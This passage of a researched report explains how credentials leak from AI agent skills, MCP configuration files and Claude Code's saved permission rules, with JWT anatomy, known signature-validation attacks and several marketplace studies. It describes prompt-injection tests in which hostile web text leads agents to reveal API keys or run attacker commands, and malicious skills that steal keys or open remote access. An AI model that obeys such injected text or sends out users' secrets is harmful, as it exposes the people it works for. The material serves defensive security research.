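# Credentials embedded in AI agent skills and tool definitions, and tokens issued at runtime

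## What is a JSON Web Token, and how does one end up in an agent's files?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task by repeatedly choosing an action, which the program performs, and reading the result. Many of these actions call outside services, such as a billing system, code host or database, that require a credential. A JSON Web Token (JWT) is a common kind of credential. It is a signed text string that carries statements about its holder, such as who issued the token, what it is for and when it expires. Developers often write a JWT, or another kind of credential called an API key, directly into the agent's files. This is called an embedded credential, and anyone who can read the files can copy and use it.

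An agent's files can include a system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions to the model, and skills. A skill is a folder with written instructions, usually in a file named SKILL.md, and often some scripts. According to *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the agent's framework puts the text of SKILL.md into the context window at runtime, and the model follows the text and runs the scripts. The context window is all the text the model can read while it works, including instructions, the user's messages and the output of tools.

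A tool definition consists of the description, parameters and connection settings that an agent uses to call a program or service. Agents reach many tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to tools and data. An MCP server connects the agent to a system such as a database. *Beware of MCP Hardcoded Credentials*, by Oliveira and Fiser of the security company Trend Micro, describes logging in to that system as one of the server's core functions. An MCP configuration file specifies how the agent reaches each server and what settings to pass to it, often including a secret.

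### Taking a token apart

An invented example skill fetches unpaid invoices from a billing service and writes a summary for the accounts team. Its token has a short header and a payload. The header gives the token type (JWT) and the signing algorithm (RS256, explained below), and the payload contains eight statements, called claims.

| Claim | Value in the invoice token | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| iss | billing-auth | Issuer: the server that made and signed the token |
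| sub | invoice-skill | Subject: the party that the claims describe |
| aud | billing-api | Audience: the service that should accept the token |
| scope | invoices:read | What the token permits |
| iat | 1796342400 | Time of issue: 4 December 2026, 00:00 UTC |
| nbf | 1796342400 | "Not before": a service must refuse the token earlier than this |
| exp | 1796343300 | Expiry: a service must refuse the token from this moment on |
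| jti | inv-0001 | A unique identifier, which helps a service to catch a replayed token |

The three times count seconds since the start of 1970 in UTC. The token is valid for 1796343300 − 1796342400 = 900 seconds and expires at 00:15 UTC.

Seven of the eight names come from Jones, Bradley and Sakimura (2015), in *JSON Web Token (JWT)*, the internet standard also known as RFC 7519. The eighth, scope, comes from OAuth 2.0, the usual framework for issuing access tokens, in which it is a space-separated list of permissions whose allowed values the issuer defines. All seven standard claims are optional, and Jones and colleagues leave each application to decide which ones it demands. This matters more than it may seem to. A JWT with no exp claim is perfectly well formed, and unless the service insists on an expiry time, it will go on accepting that token for as long as it trusts the key that signed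 it. (The standard's own worked example does have an exp, of 1300819380, which falls on 22 March 2011. The standard came out in May 2015, so its sample token had expired four years before anyone could read it there.)

In transit the token looks nothing like the table. It is three strings joined by periods (header, payload, signature), each in an encoding named Base64url. The encoder takes three bytes at a time, cuts their 24 bits into four groups of six, and uses each group to pick one character from an alphabet of 64: the letters, the digits, the hyphen and the underscore. Here is what happens to the first three characters of a header that opens with `{"alg"`:

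- The characters `{`, `"` and `a` have the byte values 123, 34 and 97.
- In binary that is 01111011 00100010 01100001.
- Regrouped in sixes: 011110 110010 001001 100001, or 30, 50, 9 and 33.
- Those positions in the alphabet hold the characters `eyJh`.

Any JSON object that starts with a brace, a quotation mark and an unaccented letter begins with `eyJ` when encoded in Base64url, so anyone who has seen a few JWTs can recognise another on sight.

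The encoding uses no key, so anyone can reverse it. Josefsson (2006), in *The Base16, Base32, and Base64 Data Encodings*, warns that such an encoding "does not provide any computational confidentiality". He mentions incidents in which a user posted the record of a network exchange to illustrate another problem and revealed a password, because it was not recognizable in its encoded form. Chen and colleagues reproduce an example of the same mistake in an agent skill, where the developer put a Base64-encoded client secret in the source code. JWTs can be encrypted, but support for encryption is optional, and anyone who holds an ordinary signed token can read all its claims.

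The third string, the signature, protects the token against changes. The issuer computes it over the encoded header and payload with a signing key. If a thief decodes the invoice token, changes exp from 2026 to 2036 and encodes it again, the old signature won't match the new text, and the thief can't compute a new one without the key.

### How a service checks a token by itself

When the token arrives, the billing service splits it at the periods, decodes the header and confirms that it accepts the algorithm listed there. It checks the signature with a key that it already holds. Then it decodes the payload and checks that aud identifies this service, that the time in nbf has passed and that the time in exp is still in the future. If any check fails, the service rejects the token. Jones and colleagues permit some leeway for clocks that disagree, "usually no more than a few minutes". That is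 small compared with a month, but a leeway of three minutes lengthens the invoice token's 900-second life by a fifth.

None of these steps involves contacting the issuer. This is much of the format's appeal, since the service can check thousands of requests without making a network call for each. But it also means the service doesn't learn when someone withdraws a token early, and will accept it until the time in its exp claim.

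How the service gets a suitable key depends on the algorithm. With HS256, the issuer and the service share a secret. The issuer feeds the secret and the text of the token into a function named HMAC-SHA-256, which returns 32 bytes (43 characters of Base64url). The service repeats the computation with its copy of the secret and compares the results. With RS256, the issuer signs with a private key, which it keeps, and the service checks the signature with the matching public key, which the issuer can publish at a web address for services to download. *JSON Web Token Best Current Practices* (Sheffer, Hardt and Jones, 2020), the security advice also known as RFC 8725, gives publishing keys this way as one example of how a service can learn which keys belong to an issuer, and it requires the service to reject a token if the key does not belong to the issuer that the token names.

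The two schemes differ most when a key leaks. Under HS256, every service that can check a token can also make one, so the secret can leak from at least two places. Anyone who finds it can create a token for any subject, with any scope and any expiry. Under RS256, services check tokens with a public key, which can't be used to make them. An attacker would need the private key, which the billing service never has.

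That holds if the service checks tokens properly, and some have not. Sheffer and colleagues describe an attack on libraries that took the algorithm from the token's own header. An attacker changed the entry to "none", and the library accepted the token without checking any signature. In another version, the attacker changed RS256 to HS256, and the library used the RSA public key, which anybody can obtain, as if it were the shared secret. They recommend that the application fix the list of permitted algorithms beforehand and tie each key to exactly one. *JSON Web Token Best Current Practices* (Sheffer, Hardt and Jones, 2026), a draft meant to replace this advice and still work in progress in August 2026, adds the case of applications that blocked "none" but accepted "noNE". It recommends listing what to allow rather than what to forbid.

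Some developers use a memorable password as their HS256 secret. Anyone who has one token signed with that secret can guess passwords offline, computing the signature each would produce until one matches. Every reader of a published skill that contains such a token can try this attack, even if the token has expired.

### Bearer tokens, refresh tokens and keys

The invoice token is a bearer token. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012) defines this as a token that anyone who has it can use in the same ways as anyone else who has it, without proving that they hold a cryptographic key. A client normally sends it in a line of the web request that begins "Authorization: Bearer". "JWT" refers to a token's format, while "bearer token" refers to how a token is used, so a bearer token doesn't have to be a JWT. It can also be a random string that means nothing in itself and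 that the service has to look up.

OAuth issuers often provide two tokens together. Jones and Hardt's sample response contains an access token that lasts 3,600 seconds and a refresh token. The client sends the access token to the service. Once that token expires, the service returns a 401 error with the code "invalid_token", and the client can exchange the refresh token for a new access token from the issuer. The refresh token usually lasts much longer. In this example, a thief could use a stolen access token for at most an hour, but with the refresh token might be able to keep getting new access tokens for as long as the issuer honours it.

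Most API keys are static, which means the service accepts them until someone revokes them, so a stolen key keeps working if nobody notices the theft. A signing key is used to make tokens rather than to access a service directly. Its holder can keep making tokens until the services stop trusting the key, and replacing one stolen token doesn't prevent this. Chen and colleagues list JWT signing secrets among the types of credential they observed in skills.

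### The invoice skill in its unsafe form

Suppose now that the developer of the invoice skill wants it to work without further fuss, and writes this:

```
# Invoice summary
1. Fetch all unpaid invoices from the billing service.
2. Send this header with every request:
   Authorization: Bearer eyJhbGciOiJSUzI1NiIsInR5cCI6IkpXVCJ9.eyJpc3Mi...
3. Group the invoices by customer and list the oldest first.
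```

The token in line 2 has the same claims as the one in the table except for exp, which is now 2111961600, or 4 December 2036. It lasts ten years (315,619,200 seconds), which is 350,688 times as long as the original. Both expiry times have ten digits, so the two tokens are the same length. They differ in at most a dozen characters of the payload and in the signature, which looks random in either case. A colleague who reviews SKILL.md cannot tell without decoding the token whether it expired months ago or will work until 2036.

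The long life is deliberate, because an embedded token has to be valid whenever the agent next runs, which may be a year away. If the developer had pasted in the 900-second token at midnight, the skill would have stopped working at 00:15, plus whatever leeway the service allows. A developer who means to embed a token will therefore ask the issuer for the longest life available, or use a static key instead, and these are the credentials that do the most harm when they leak.

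SKILL.md is only one of the places where developers write them:

- The system prompt, as in "use this key when you call the billing service".
- SKILL.md itself, or other documentation in the same folder.
- A script that comes with the skill, where the credential sits in a variable or in the code that builds the request.
- The default value of a tool's parameter. The developer gives the tool an `api_token` parameter and fills it in, so that the model need not supply one. Chen and colleagues show a close relative of this in a web-scraping skill, where a class of request headers has a complete session cookie as its default. Everyone who installs the skill sends that cookie with every request and may never know it.
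- The env and header fields of an MCP configuration file. The env field holds environment variables for a server that the agent's program starts on the same machine, and the header field holds what the program sends to a remote server over the web.

A credential in the system prompt or in SKILL.md routinely enters the context window. So does one stored as a default value in a tool definition, if the framework passes that value to the model with the rest of the definition. A credential in a script or configuration file normally stays out of the context window until the agent opens the file or the script prints the value.

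### Why developers do it

Tokens often end up in an agent's files because people want the agent to run unattended. In the standard OAuth flow, the data's owner approves the client's request before the issuer provides a token. An agent that summarises invoices at three in the morning has nobody available to approve its request. It can still obtain a token at runtime without a person present, but that requires an issuer and some setup, whereas a pasted key works immediately.

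Setup guides also recommend storing credentials in plaintext files. The suggested configuration that Oliveira and Fiser reviewed for Jira, a tracker for software tasks, puts the usernames and API tokens for Jira and its sister product Confluence in a plaintext JSON file. Nearly half of the MCP servers they collected recommend a plaintext .env file instead, which they consider no safer. Trend Micro sells products that find exposed secrets, so it benefits if the problem looks large, but readers can check examples like the Jira configuration themselves. The two researchers found no way to make the Claude desktop application fetch a secret from the operating system's protected store, so they wrote two scripts to do it. Their article is undated and its server counts stop at July 2025, so the application may have changed since.

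Chen and colleagues found that developers publish personal prototype scripts with the credentials still inside, most often in web scraping, where the target sites require a login. While the skill was on the developer's own laptop, perhaps only one person read the token in SKILL.md. Publishing the skill means copying its folder of text files to a public repository. Nothing in the files has to change for the skill to work, so the token is copied with them.

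## How do agent skills expose credentials?

Developers share skills on marketplace websites, where anyone can install them. A published skill can expose credentials in two ways. If the developer left a token in the files, everyone who downloads the skill receives it. A skill can also expose the credentials of the person who installs it, for instance by printing them while it runs, even if its files contain no secrets. Chen and colleagues looked for both kinds of exposure on SkillsMP, a large open marketplace.

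### From 17,022 skills to 520

On 12 February 2026, Chen and colleagues copied the SkillsMP catalogue of 170,226 skills and randomly sampled 17,022 of them. About half (8,679) matched a keyword search for terms such as known key prefixes, the phrase "Authorization: Bearer" and the word SECRET. Most such matches are harmless, because many skills tell the user "you will need an API key". The researchers therefore kept a match in prose only if a credential word appeared within three sentences of a verb such as "send", "store" or "log", or if the wording resembled a prompt injection or an attempt to coax a secret out of someone. They kept a match in code only if the program passed the credential to a function that sends data over the network or writes to a log or file. This left 3,156 skills. The invoice skill would probably have been among them, because its instructions put "Send this header"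 right next to the token.

They then ran each of the 3,156 skills in an isolated container with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. They supplied mock credentials through environment variables, configuration files and the skill's own login parameters, and put a unique marker in each credential to make it traceable. They ran every skill three times on an ordinary request based on its description and three times on material containing hostile text, such as a web page with an instruction to output the API key. They kept the 1,427 skills that showed signs of a leak in at least two ordinary runs or at least one hostile run.

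Three of the researchers read all 1,427 skills and compared what each one did with what its documentation said. A skill that sends a key to the service it claims to use is working as intended, and they classed 907 skills as harmless for reasons like this. The remaining 520 had 1,708 separate issues. The researchers attributed 437 of these skills to negligence and 83 to malice, and they agreed closely with one another (a mean Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce).

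So 3.1% of the sampled skills leaked credentials in some way. With a sample this large, the sampling error is only about a quarter of a percentage point either way. Two limits in the study's design matter more, and both make the count too low. The code analysis doesn't follow a secret from one variable to another, so it misses a script that stores a key in `x` and later sends `x`. The container also stopped each run after 120 seconds.

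The count of 437 negligent skills may also be too high, because 237 of them met the threshold only in the hostile runs. Claude Code can run shell commands, so if hostile text led the agent to reveal an API key, the agent might have read the environment variable itself, without using the skill. Chen and colleagues don't describe a control run that gave the agent the same text with no skill installed.

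Some of the 237 leaks may be due more to the agent than to the skill. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence for this in *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills*. They gave an agent hostile text along with each of 200 skills that a scanner had flagged, and in 97 cases the agent ran the attacker's command. When they repeated those 97 cases with a tool that doesn't interpret shell commands, the attack reached the skill's own code in only 10. In nearly all the original cases, the agent's shell had run the command before the skill started. Their test concerned running commands rather than revealing credentials, and it used a small model (GPT-4o mini), so the proportion doesn't carry over to the 237 leaks.

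### The four negligent patterns

Chen and colleagues sorted the negligent skills' 1,371 issues into four patterns. One skill can show several of them.

| Pattern | Issues | Skills | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed output | 1,007 | 352 | A script prints a token while it runs |
| Hardcoded credentials | 249 | 107 | The developer writes an API key into the source code |
| Insecure storage | 110 | 77 | A script passes a password as a command-line argument |
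| Leftover files | 5 | 5 | A script leaves a private key in a temporary folder |

Printed output accounts for 73.5% of the negligent issues. Li and colleagues also give 73.5% as its share of all credential-leak issues, but its share of all 1,708 issues would be 59%.

Other programs on the same machine can read a password passed as a command-line argument, and some agent frameworks record every command they run. Credentials can also remain in leftover files such as shell histories and caches. One skill for packaging Mac applications wrote a 4096-bit private key to the system's temporary folder during code signing. Another program could copy the key before the skill deleted it, then sign software in the developer's name.

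### How a print statement leaks a token

Suppose the developer of the invoice skill takes the token out of SKILL.md and has each user supply their own through an environment variable. The files now contain no secret. While testing, the developer adds a line to see why a request fails, and forgets to remove it:

```
token = os.environ["BILLING_TOKEN"]
headers = {"Authorization": "Bearer " + token}
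print("Request headers:", headers)
```

Here is what happens when a user's agent runs this script:

1. The agent reads SKILL.md, which tells it to run the script. The token isn't in the context window yet, and neither is the script. According to Anthropic's *Agent Skills*, the documentation for its own products, the model receives only a script's output and never its code.
2. The script reads the user's token from the environment and prints the headers to standard output, the channel that normally puts text on a terminal screen.
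3. The agent's framework captures that output and returns it to the model as the result of the command.
4. The token is now part of the conversation. The model can read it at every later step, and if the model runs on a provider's servers, the token has gone there too.
5. Anyone who can put a request to the agent can ask it to show the tokens in the output. Hostile text in a web page or email that the agent reads later can make the same request.

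On the developer's laptop, the process ended at step 2, with a line of text that only the developer saw. Sending that line to standard error, the separate channel for diagnostics, wouldn't hide it from the agent. Agent Skills' *Using scripts*, a guide for skill writers, recommends that channel for warnings and progress messages but explains that the agent reads both standard output and standard error.

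Chen and colleagues found this fault in a Google Workspace skill that printed the user's access token and refresh token together. They confirmed in the sandbox that an attacker could extract both tokens. With the refresh token, an attacker might keep access even after the access token expires.

Once a credential enters the conversation, it is hard to tell where it will end up. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) points out that the surrounding systems store and retrieve text but weren't designed to keep secrets. *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (2026) gives the example of an agent's console, which may mask a credential on the user's screen while the full value still goes into a log.

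Estimates of how common this fault is differ between studies. Li and colleagues searched all 48,682 skills on ClawHub, another large marketplace, for code that passes a credential to a print statement. Their program flagged 2,511 skills. Of these, 433 had some sign of a credential near the print statement, and the researchers read every one. Only 22 printed a real secret. The others printed harmless things such as host names, file paths or a masked preview of a key. The researchers also checked 100 of the remaining 2,078 flagged skills and found 6 more leaks, which suggests about 125 in that group.

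That makes roughly 147 leaking skills, or 0.3% of ClawHub, and the top of the sampling range is about 0.6%. Chen and colleagues found a higher rate, with 352 skills, or 2.1% of their sample. They studied different marketplaces, ran the skills to catch secrets that appear only at runtime, and also counted leaks that needed hostile text. Nobody has run both methods on the same skills, so it isn't clear how much each difference contributes to the gap. Li and colleagues call these leaks rare, which seems fair for ClawHub, but their method covers only Python and JavaScript, and they treat their confirmed count as a minimum.

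### What "exploitable" means

In sandbox tests by Chen and colleagues, 466 of the 520 skills (89.6%) leaked a mock credential through at least one channel at runtime. The paper's abstract instead gives 89.6% as the share of leaked credentials that are "immediately exploitable". The paper reports no attempt to log in with a real credential, so the figure doesn't show how many working credentials an attacker could have collected.

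The paper also describes these 466 skills as leaking "during normal execution", which is hard to reconcile with its own classification. Only 283 of the 520 skills leaked in two or more of the three ordinary runs. For the 466 figure to be right, at least 183 of the other 237 must have leaked in exactly one ordinary run, which is possible, but the paper doesn't report it. The remaining 54 skills reportedly contain hardcoded credentials but leak nothing at runtime, which is also odd because the sandbox stage was supposed to keep only skills that showed some sign of a runtime leak.

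### Secrets in the published files

The fault in the original invoice skill is a hardcoded credential. Chen and colleagues found hardcoded credentials in 107 of the 17,022 skills they sampled, or 0.6%. The 3.1% figure is about five times higher because it covers every kind of leak. If the sample is representative, about 1,070 skills on SkillsMP contained a hardcoded credential in February 2026.

These 107 skills account for 249 issues. The published percentages correspond to 74 API keys, 61 tokens, 49 passwords or similar secrets and 22 OAuth credentials, with the rest in smaller groups. Chen and colleagues don't count JWTs separately. They group them with session cookies and signing secrets, but a JWT can also be an OAuth credential. They don't report expiry times, so some of these tokens may have expired before anyone found them.

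The session cookie in the web-scraping skill contained several login tokens, so anyone who installed the skill could have copied the cookie and used the developer's logged-in account. Another developer had encoded a client secret in Base64. A client secret is the password an application uses to identify itself to an OAuth issuer, so anyone who decodes it may be able to impersonate the developer's application.

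For 72% of the 107 skills, the developers' notes on their code changes mention an AI assistant such as Copilot, Claude or ChatGPT. Chen and colleagues suggest that these assistants spread insecure habits. That may be true, but the paper gives no comparable figure for skills without hardcoded credentials. The share could be just as high for those skills, since people who write skills for AI agents presumably use AI assistants often.

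### Why deleting the secret doesn't remove it

Most skills are stored in Git repositories, which keep a history of every change. When a developer deletes a token from SKILL.md, the old version containing the token stays in the history. Other people may also have forked the repository, making their own copies of it. A fork doesn't get later changes unless its owner asks for them, so it keeps any token that was there when it was made.

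Chen and colleagues found credentials in over 50 independent forks after the original developers had removed them. They don't say how many forks they checked, so we can't calculate how often removed credentials remain in forks. The developer can do little about these copies. GitHub's *Removing sensitive data from a repository* explains how to rewrite a repository's history, but warns that the old versions may remain in clones and forks, in GitHub's cached pages and in pull requests that refer to them.

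Skills also spread through copying. Li and colleagues found 2,538 groups of near-identical skills on ClawHub, and in about a fifth of the groups, the copies came from different authors. A secret in one of those skills could appear under another author's name with no link to the original.

The paper gives inconsistent figures for the clean-up. It reports that developers fixed 98 of 107 hardcoded cases (91.6%), but elsewhere says that 107 repositories removed their credentials, which would be all of them. Either way, the rate applies only to hardcoded credentials, and deleting a credential from a file doesn't disable it. *AI agents are all the rage—but research shows they leak private data*, a news item from Wake Forest University, a co-author's institution, claims that developers fixed most of the flaws caused by negligent coding, but the paper gives no repair rate for the 352 skills that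 print secrets.

### Malicious skills

The 83 malicious skills mostly target credentials that the user already has. The most common pattern, found in 55 of them, gives an attacker remote control of the user's machine. Thirty-four skills disguise what their code does, usually by encoding it, and 16 steal credentials directly, for example by copying the user's private keys or tricking the user into typing a password. These groups overlap because 31 of the skills combine several patterns. Typically, the disguise gets the skill past a scanner, and the hidden code then opens the remote connection.

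One skill that offered weather forecasts also read the user's credential file and sent the contents to an outside address. Its description was accurate but omitted this, so a reviewer who read only the description would not have noticed. The code alone can also be ambiguous, because many legitimate skills read a key and send it to a web service. Chen and colleagues report that 76.3% of the 520 cases, which include negligent ones, came to light only when they considered the description and the code together.

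SkillsMP removed all 83 after the researchers reported them. Copying also spreads malicious code. The researchers found one piece in 330 files across 70 repositories, under 15 different skill names.

### Why Snyk's rate is higher

Snyk, which sells security software, gives a higher figure in *280+ Leaky Skills* (2026). It scanned the 3,984 skills then on ClawHub and reported that 283 (7.1%) instruct agents to mishandle secrets.

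One of its examples is a skill that gives an agent an email address. The skill's SKILL.md file contains instructions for the agent to save the user's API key in its memory, copy the key into web requests and show the user an inbox address that contains the key. Another skill, buy-anything, has the agent ask for a credit card number and security code, put them into a command and offer to remember them for next time. Such skills can be dangerous even if their published files contain no secrets, because users supply the secrets when they follow the instructions, and the model handles them in plain text from then on.

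Snyk's 7.1% is the share of skills whose instructions a scanner judged unsafe. Chen and colleagues' 3.1% is the share in which reviewers confirmed a leak after running the skill. A skill can count towards Snyk's figure before any user has given it a key, and a skill with safe instructions can count towards Chen and colleagues' figure if a leftover print statement in its script exposes a credential. Because the figures measure different things, they don't show that skills on ClawHub leak credentials twice as often as those on SkillsMP.

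The figures for hardcoded secrets are more directly comparable. *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills*, a later write-up of the same research by Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues, reports such secrets in 34 ClawHub skills. That is 0.9% of 3,984, although the paper's chart gives 0.7%. Both are close to the 0.6% on SkillsMP. Some of the 34 may be deliberate, since people who write malicious skills include passwords of their own, for instance to lock an archive so that virus scanners can't open it.

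Snyk's (2026) wider audit from February gives a much higher figure for hardcoded secrets, 10.9% of ClawHub skills, which is probably a copying error. The same table gives exactly 10.9% for suspicious downloads, and the later chart shows 10.9% for downloads but 0.7% for secrets.

The 7.1% should also be treated with caution. Snyk's scanner combines language models with fixed rules, and the company reports a false-alarm rate only for its most severe categories, which don't include credential handling. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues say that manual review confirmed the rates, but they don't say how many of the 283 anyone read. Automated scans can be badly wrong. When Li and colleagues ran a simple text search of SKILL.md files for instructions that export a secret, they got 2,232 matches, and the ones they checked were security warnings and placeholders. Snyk's scanner may well do better than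 a text search. A survey, *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026), cites a similar result for malicious skills. Of 2,887 that scanners had flagged, only 0.52% still looked suspect once researchers considered the surrounding repository.

Reviewers of the same skill can disagree about whether it is malicious. Snyk presents buy-anything as a working product with an unsafe design. *ClawdPwned*, an audit of 2,556 skills for the OpenClaw assistant, lists it among 49 likely malicious skills, on the grounds that it harvests full card details and makes purchases by itself.

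## How many credentials sit in tool configuration files, and why do scanners miss them?

A developer who keeps the token out of the invoice skill still has to put it somewhere, and a common place is a configuration file. In a project that uses Claude Code, the settings for the project's MCP servers go into a file named .mcp.json, according to documentation from Anthropic. The entry for the billing service might contain either of these lines:

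```
"env": { "BILLING_TOKEN": "eyJhbGciOiJSUzI1NiIsInR5cCI6IkpXVCJ9..." }
"env": { "BILLING_TOKEN": "${BILLING_TOKEN}" }
```

The first line contains the token itself, while the second names a variable that holds it. Claude Code looks up the variable's value on the developer's machine when it starts the server, so anyone else who reads the file learns only the variable's name. Teams often commit this file to their Git repository so that everyone has the same tools. If the repository is public, anyone can read a token written as in the first line.

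Five firms have counted credentials like that one in public files. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) covers MCP configuration files, and Radware's *The New .env* covers the instruction files, such as GEMINI.md, that coding agents read at the start of a session. News reports describe the other three counts: Hush Security's in Help Net Security's *Hardcoded MCP credentials found in public GitHub files*, Apiiro's in iTnews' *"Don't ask again" in Anthropic's Claude Code leaks developer secrets*, and Lakera's in TechTalks' *Claude Code is leaking API keys into public package registries* (2026).

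| Firm | What it searched | What it found | Did it test the credentials? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitGuardian | MCP configuration files on public GitHub, 2025 | 24,008 unique secrets | Yes, and 2,117 worked |
| Hush Security | About 82,000 configuration files on public GitHub | A literal credential in 12% of credential slots | No |
| Apiiro | 104,185 copies of Claude Code's local settings file on public GitHub | 1,379 distinct secrets in 1,122 files | No |
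| Lakera | 428 copies of the same file in published npm packages | Credentials in 33 files | TechTalks calls them live but describes no test |
| Radware | About 100,000 agent instruction files on public GitHub | About 100 valuable secrets and 300 weaker ones | Some, and 60% of those it could test worked |

Like Trend Micro, all five sell security products. Their counts also don't show whether anyone misused the secrets or how many more are in private files. The private total may be much larger, since GitGuardian found at least one secret in 32.2% of the internal repositories it monitored, compared with 5.6% of the public ones.

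### Reading the counts

GitGuardian monitors new commits across public GitHub, so its figure comes closest to a full count, at least of the secrets its software recognises. It found 28.65 million new secrets there in 2025, only about one in 1,200 of them in an MCP configuration file. It doesn't say how many MCP files it scanned, so readers can't work out how likely such a file is to contain a secret.

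Among the MCP secrets that worked, GitGuardian found Google API keys most often (19.2%), followed by PostgreSQL connection strings (14%), which usually include a username and password.

The 2,117 working secrets are 8.8% of GitGuardian's total, compared with Radware's 60%, but the two companies calculate their rates differently. GitGuardian divides by every secret it found, including those it can't test, while Radware divides only by the keys that gave a clear answer. If a scan found 100 secrets, could test 15 of them and saw 9 work, the rate would be 9% by GitGuardian's method and 60% by Radware's. The true share of working credentials in MCP files is therefore probably above 8.8%, though the published figures aren't enough to calculate how far above.

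Hush counted slots, the places in a configuration where a credential belongs, such as the BILLING_TOKEN entry above. Most slots held a reference, a placeholder, a prompt for the user or nothing, instead of a literal credential. Of the literal credentials, 24% (about 3% of all slots) were of types that give broad access and never expire by design. Hush also reports that 80% of credentials with a defined expiry policy don't expire by default. That figure excludes credentials with no defined policy, which may be numerous because 55% of the literal credentials had no format that would identify their maker.

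Hush describes its figures as minimums because GitHub's code search covers only each repository's default branch, skips forks and limits the results of each query. That is right for the number of exposed secrets, but a percentage could be too high or too low, depending on which files the search returned.

Hush also looked at up to seven earlier versions of each of 7,681 configurations that contained credentials. In 243 of these configurations (3.2%), someone had removed a secret from the current file, but an earlier version still contained it.

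Radware found a much lower rate: about 100 valuable secrets in 100,000 files, or 0.1%. Its summary gives 0.7% for one common file type, AGENT.md, but that includes weak credentials such as passwords for test databases. Without those, the rate is 24 in 14,289, or 0.17%.

Apiiro's rate is about 1.1% of files. Some coverage, including Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners' secrets on GitHub*, attributes 2,539 secrets to the 104,185 settings files. That total, from 1,994 repositories, also includes secrets from older versions of the files, a settings file that teams share on purpose, and saved agent conversations. menow.fr's *Claude Code* points out that it already includes the 1,379 secrets, so the two numbers shouldn't be added.

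### How one click saves a token

The secrets in Apiiro's count mostly got into the settings file through a feature that saves developers from approving the same command repeatedly. With the invoice token, it would work like this:

1. The agent wants to fetch the unpaid invoices and proposes a command with the token in it. Claude Code asks for permission, as it does before most shell commands.
2. The developer, who has already answered many such questions, chooses "Yes, and don't ask again".
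3. Claude Code writes a rule to .claude/settings.local.json in the project folder. Sometimes the rule is a pattern that covers many commands. If it is the exact command, the token goes into the file in plain text.
4. When Claude Code first writes this file in a Git repository, it adds the filename to the developer's personal ignore list, which tells Git on that computer to leave the file out of commits. It doesn't change the project's own list, .gitignore, which travels with the repository.
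5. Someone commits the file where the personal list gives no protection. The project folder may have become a repository only later, or the developer may have copied the project to another machine. Git also keeps tracking a file that somebody committed earlier, whatever the ignore lists contain.
6. The developer uploads the commit to a public repository, and the token is there for anyone to copy.

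After step 3, the file might contain:

```
"allow": [
  "Bash(npm test:*)",
  "Bash(curl -H \"Authorization: Bearer eyJhbGciOi...\" billing-api/invoices)"
]
```

The first rule is a pattern and contains no credential. The second matches only that exact command, so it stops being useful when the token changes. The old token still stays in the file. GitLab's *How to prevent leaks from Claude Code's 'Don't ask again' file* shows a similar rule containing one of GitLab's own access tokens.

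The 1,379 secrets included 379 database passwords, 122 service_role keys for the database platform Supabase, and 43 logins for public servers. Apiiro judged them by format and context without trying any, although one organisation it notified confirmed that its key had been live.

The file can also leak through npm, the public registry from which developers install JavaScript packages. A developer who publishes a project folder there may include the hidden settings folder. Lakera found credentials in 33 of 428 files published this way, or 7.7%, about seven times Apiiro's rate. Neither article explains the difference. Lakera's sample is small, and the two firms may have defined credentials differently.

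Boris Cherny, who heads Claude Code at Anthropic, replied to Apiiro's findings on Hacker News. He argued that people must have created and committed the exposed files by hand, because Claude Code configures Git to ignore the file when it creates it. But steps 4 and 5 show how a file that Claude Code created could still end up in a commit. Apiiro also found that in 539 of 1,105 affected repositories, Claude was listed as co-author of a commit that changed the file. This suggests that the agent often took part, though it doesn't establish who decided to include the file.

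Radware found less AI involvement in the instruction files it studied. Only 10% to 16% of the commits that introduced a secret mentioned an AI tool, and Radware concludes that people typed most of the keys themselves. That is plausible, but a developer can use an AI assistant without leaving a trace in the commit.

Users had reported the settings-file problem since August 2025, and Apiiro reproduced it with Claude models that were current in November 2026. Cherny said his team planned to try basic secret scanning and a change to auto mode, a setting that replaces the lists of approved commands. He agreed with a reader that the same exposure could happen in auto mode.

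### Why the keys are in the files

One cause is setup guides. GitGuardian points to instructions for popular MCP servers that put the key straight into the configuration. The guide for a server that connects to Figma, a design tool, shows the argument `--figma-api-key=YOUR-KEY`, and examples for PostgreSQL servers show a full connection string that includes the password. A developer who follows the example replaces YOUR-KEY with a real key, in a file the team may then commit. The habit is older than MCP. In earlier research on how teams build and run software, Oliveira and Fiser found secrets in .env files, containers and logs.

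Even a configuration file that never leaves the computer may be easy to read. Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* reports that Claude's desktop application on a Mac had a configuration file with the permissions `-rw-r--r--`, which let the owner change the file and every user of the machine read it. Malware running under the owner's account could also read it, as could a backup program that copies files to the cloud. Trail of Bits found the same permissions on conversation logs from the coding tools Cursor and Windsurf, which can contain keys because some users type them into the chat.

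A community-made server for Figma saved the user's token to a file that, on some machines, other users could also change. An attacker could replace the token with one for the attacker's own account, and the victim would then save confidential designs to that account without noticing.

According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code keeps the five most recent backups of its configuration files, so a secret that a developer deletes from a configuration file may remain in a backup for a while.

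MCP has supported OAuth since March 2025, but Trail of Bits points out that not every service behind an MCP server does, so many servers give users little choice but to supply a static key. The most cited measurement comes from *State of MCP Server Security 2025*, which Skverer (2025) wrote for the security company Astrix. He downloaded the README file, the page of introductory documentation, from 5,205 GitHub repositories and had a language model sort the servers by the credentials mentioned there. About 53% used static API keys or personal access tokens, and 8.5% used OAuth. The model couldn't classify another 26.4%, and the remaining 12% apparently needed no credential.

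Among the servers that the model could classify and that needed credentials, static credentials account for 86% and OAuth for 14%. The unclassified group is large enough to change those proportions considerably, and the model classified servers from their READMEs without examining the code. The sample also favours popular repositories.

Skverer's sample is also probably smaller than the 5,205 servers usually described. He reports that about 30% of the downloaded repositories turned out not to be real MCP servers, which would leave about 3,600. He also reports that the servers he collected were about 19% of an estimated 20,000, or about 3,800. His figures are more than a year old, but *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, November 2026) still cites them as evidence that static keys are the norm.

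### JWTs that last ten years

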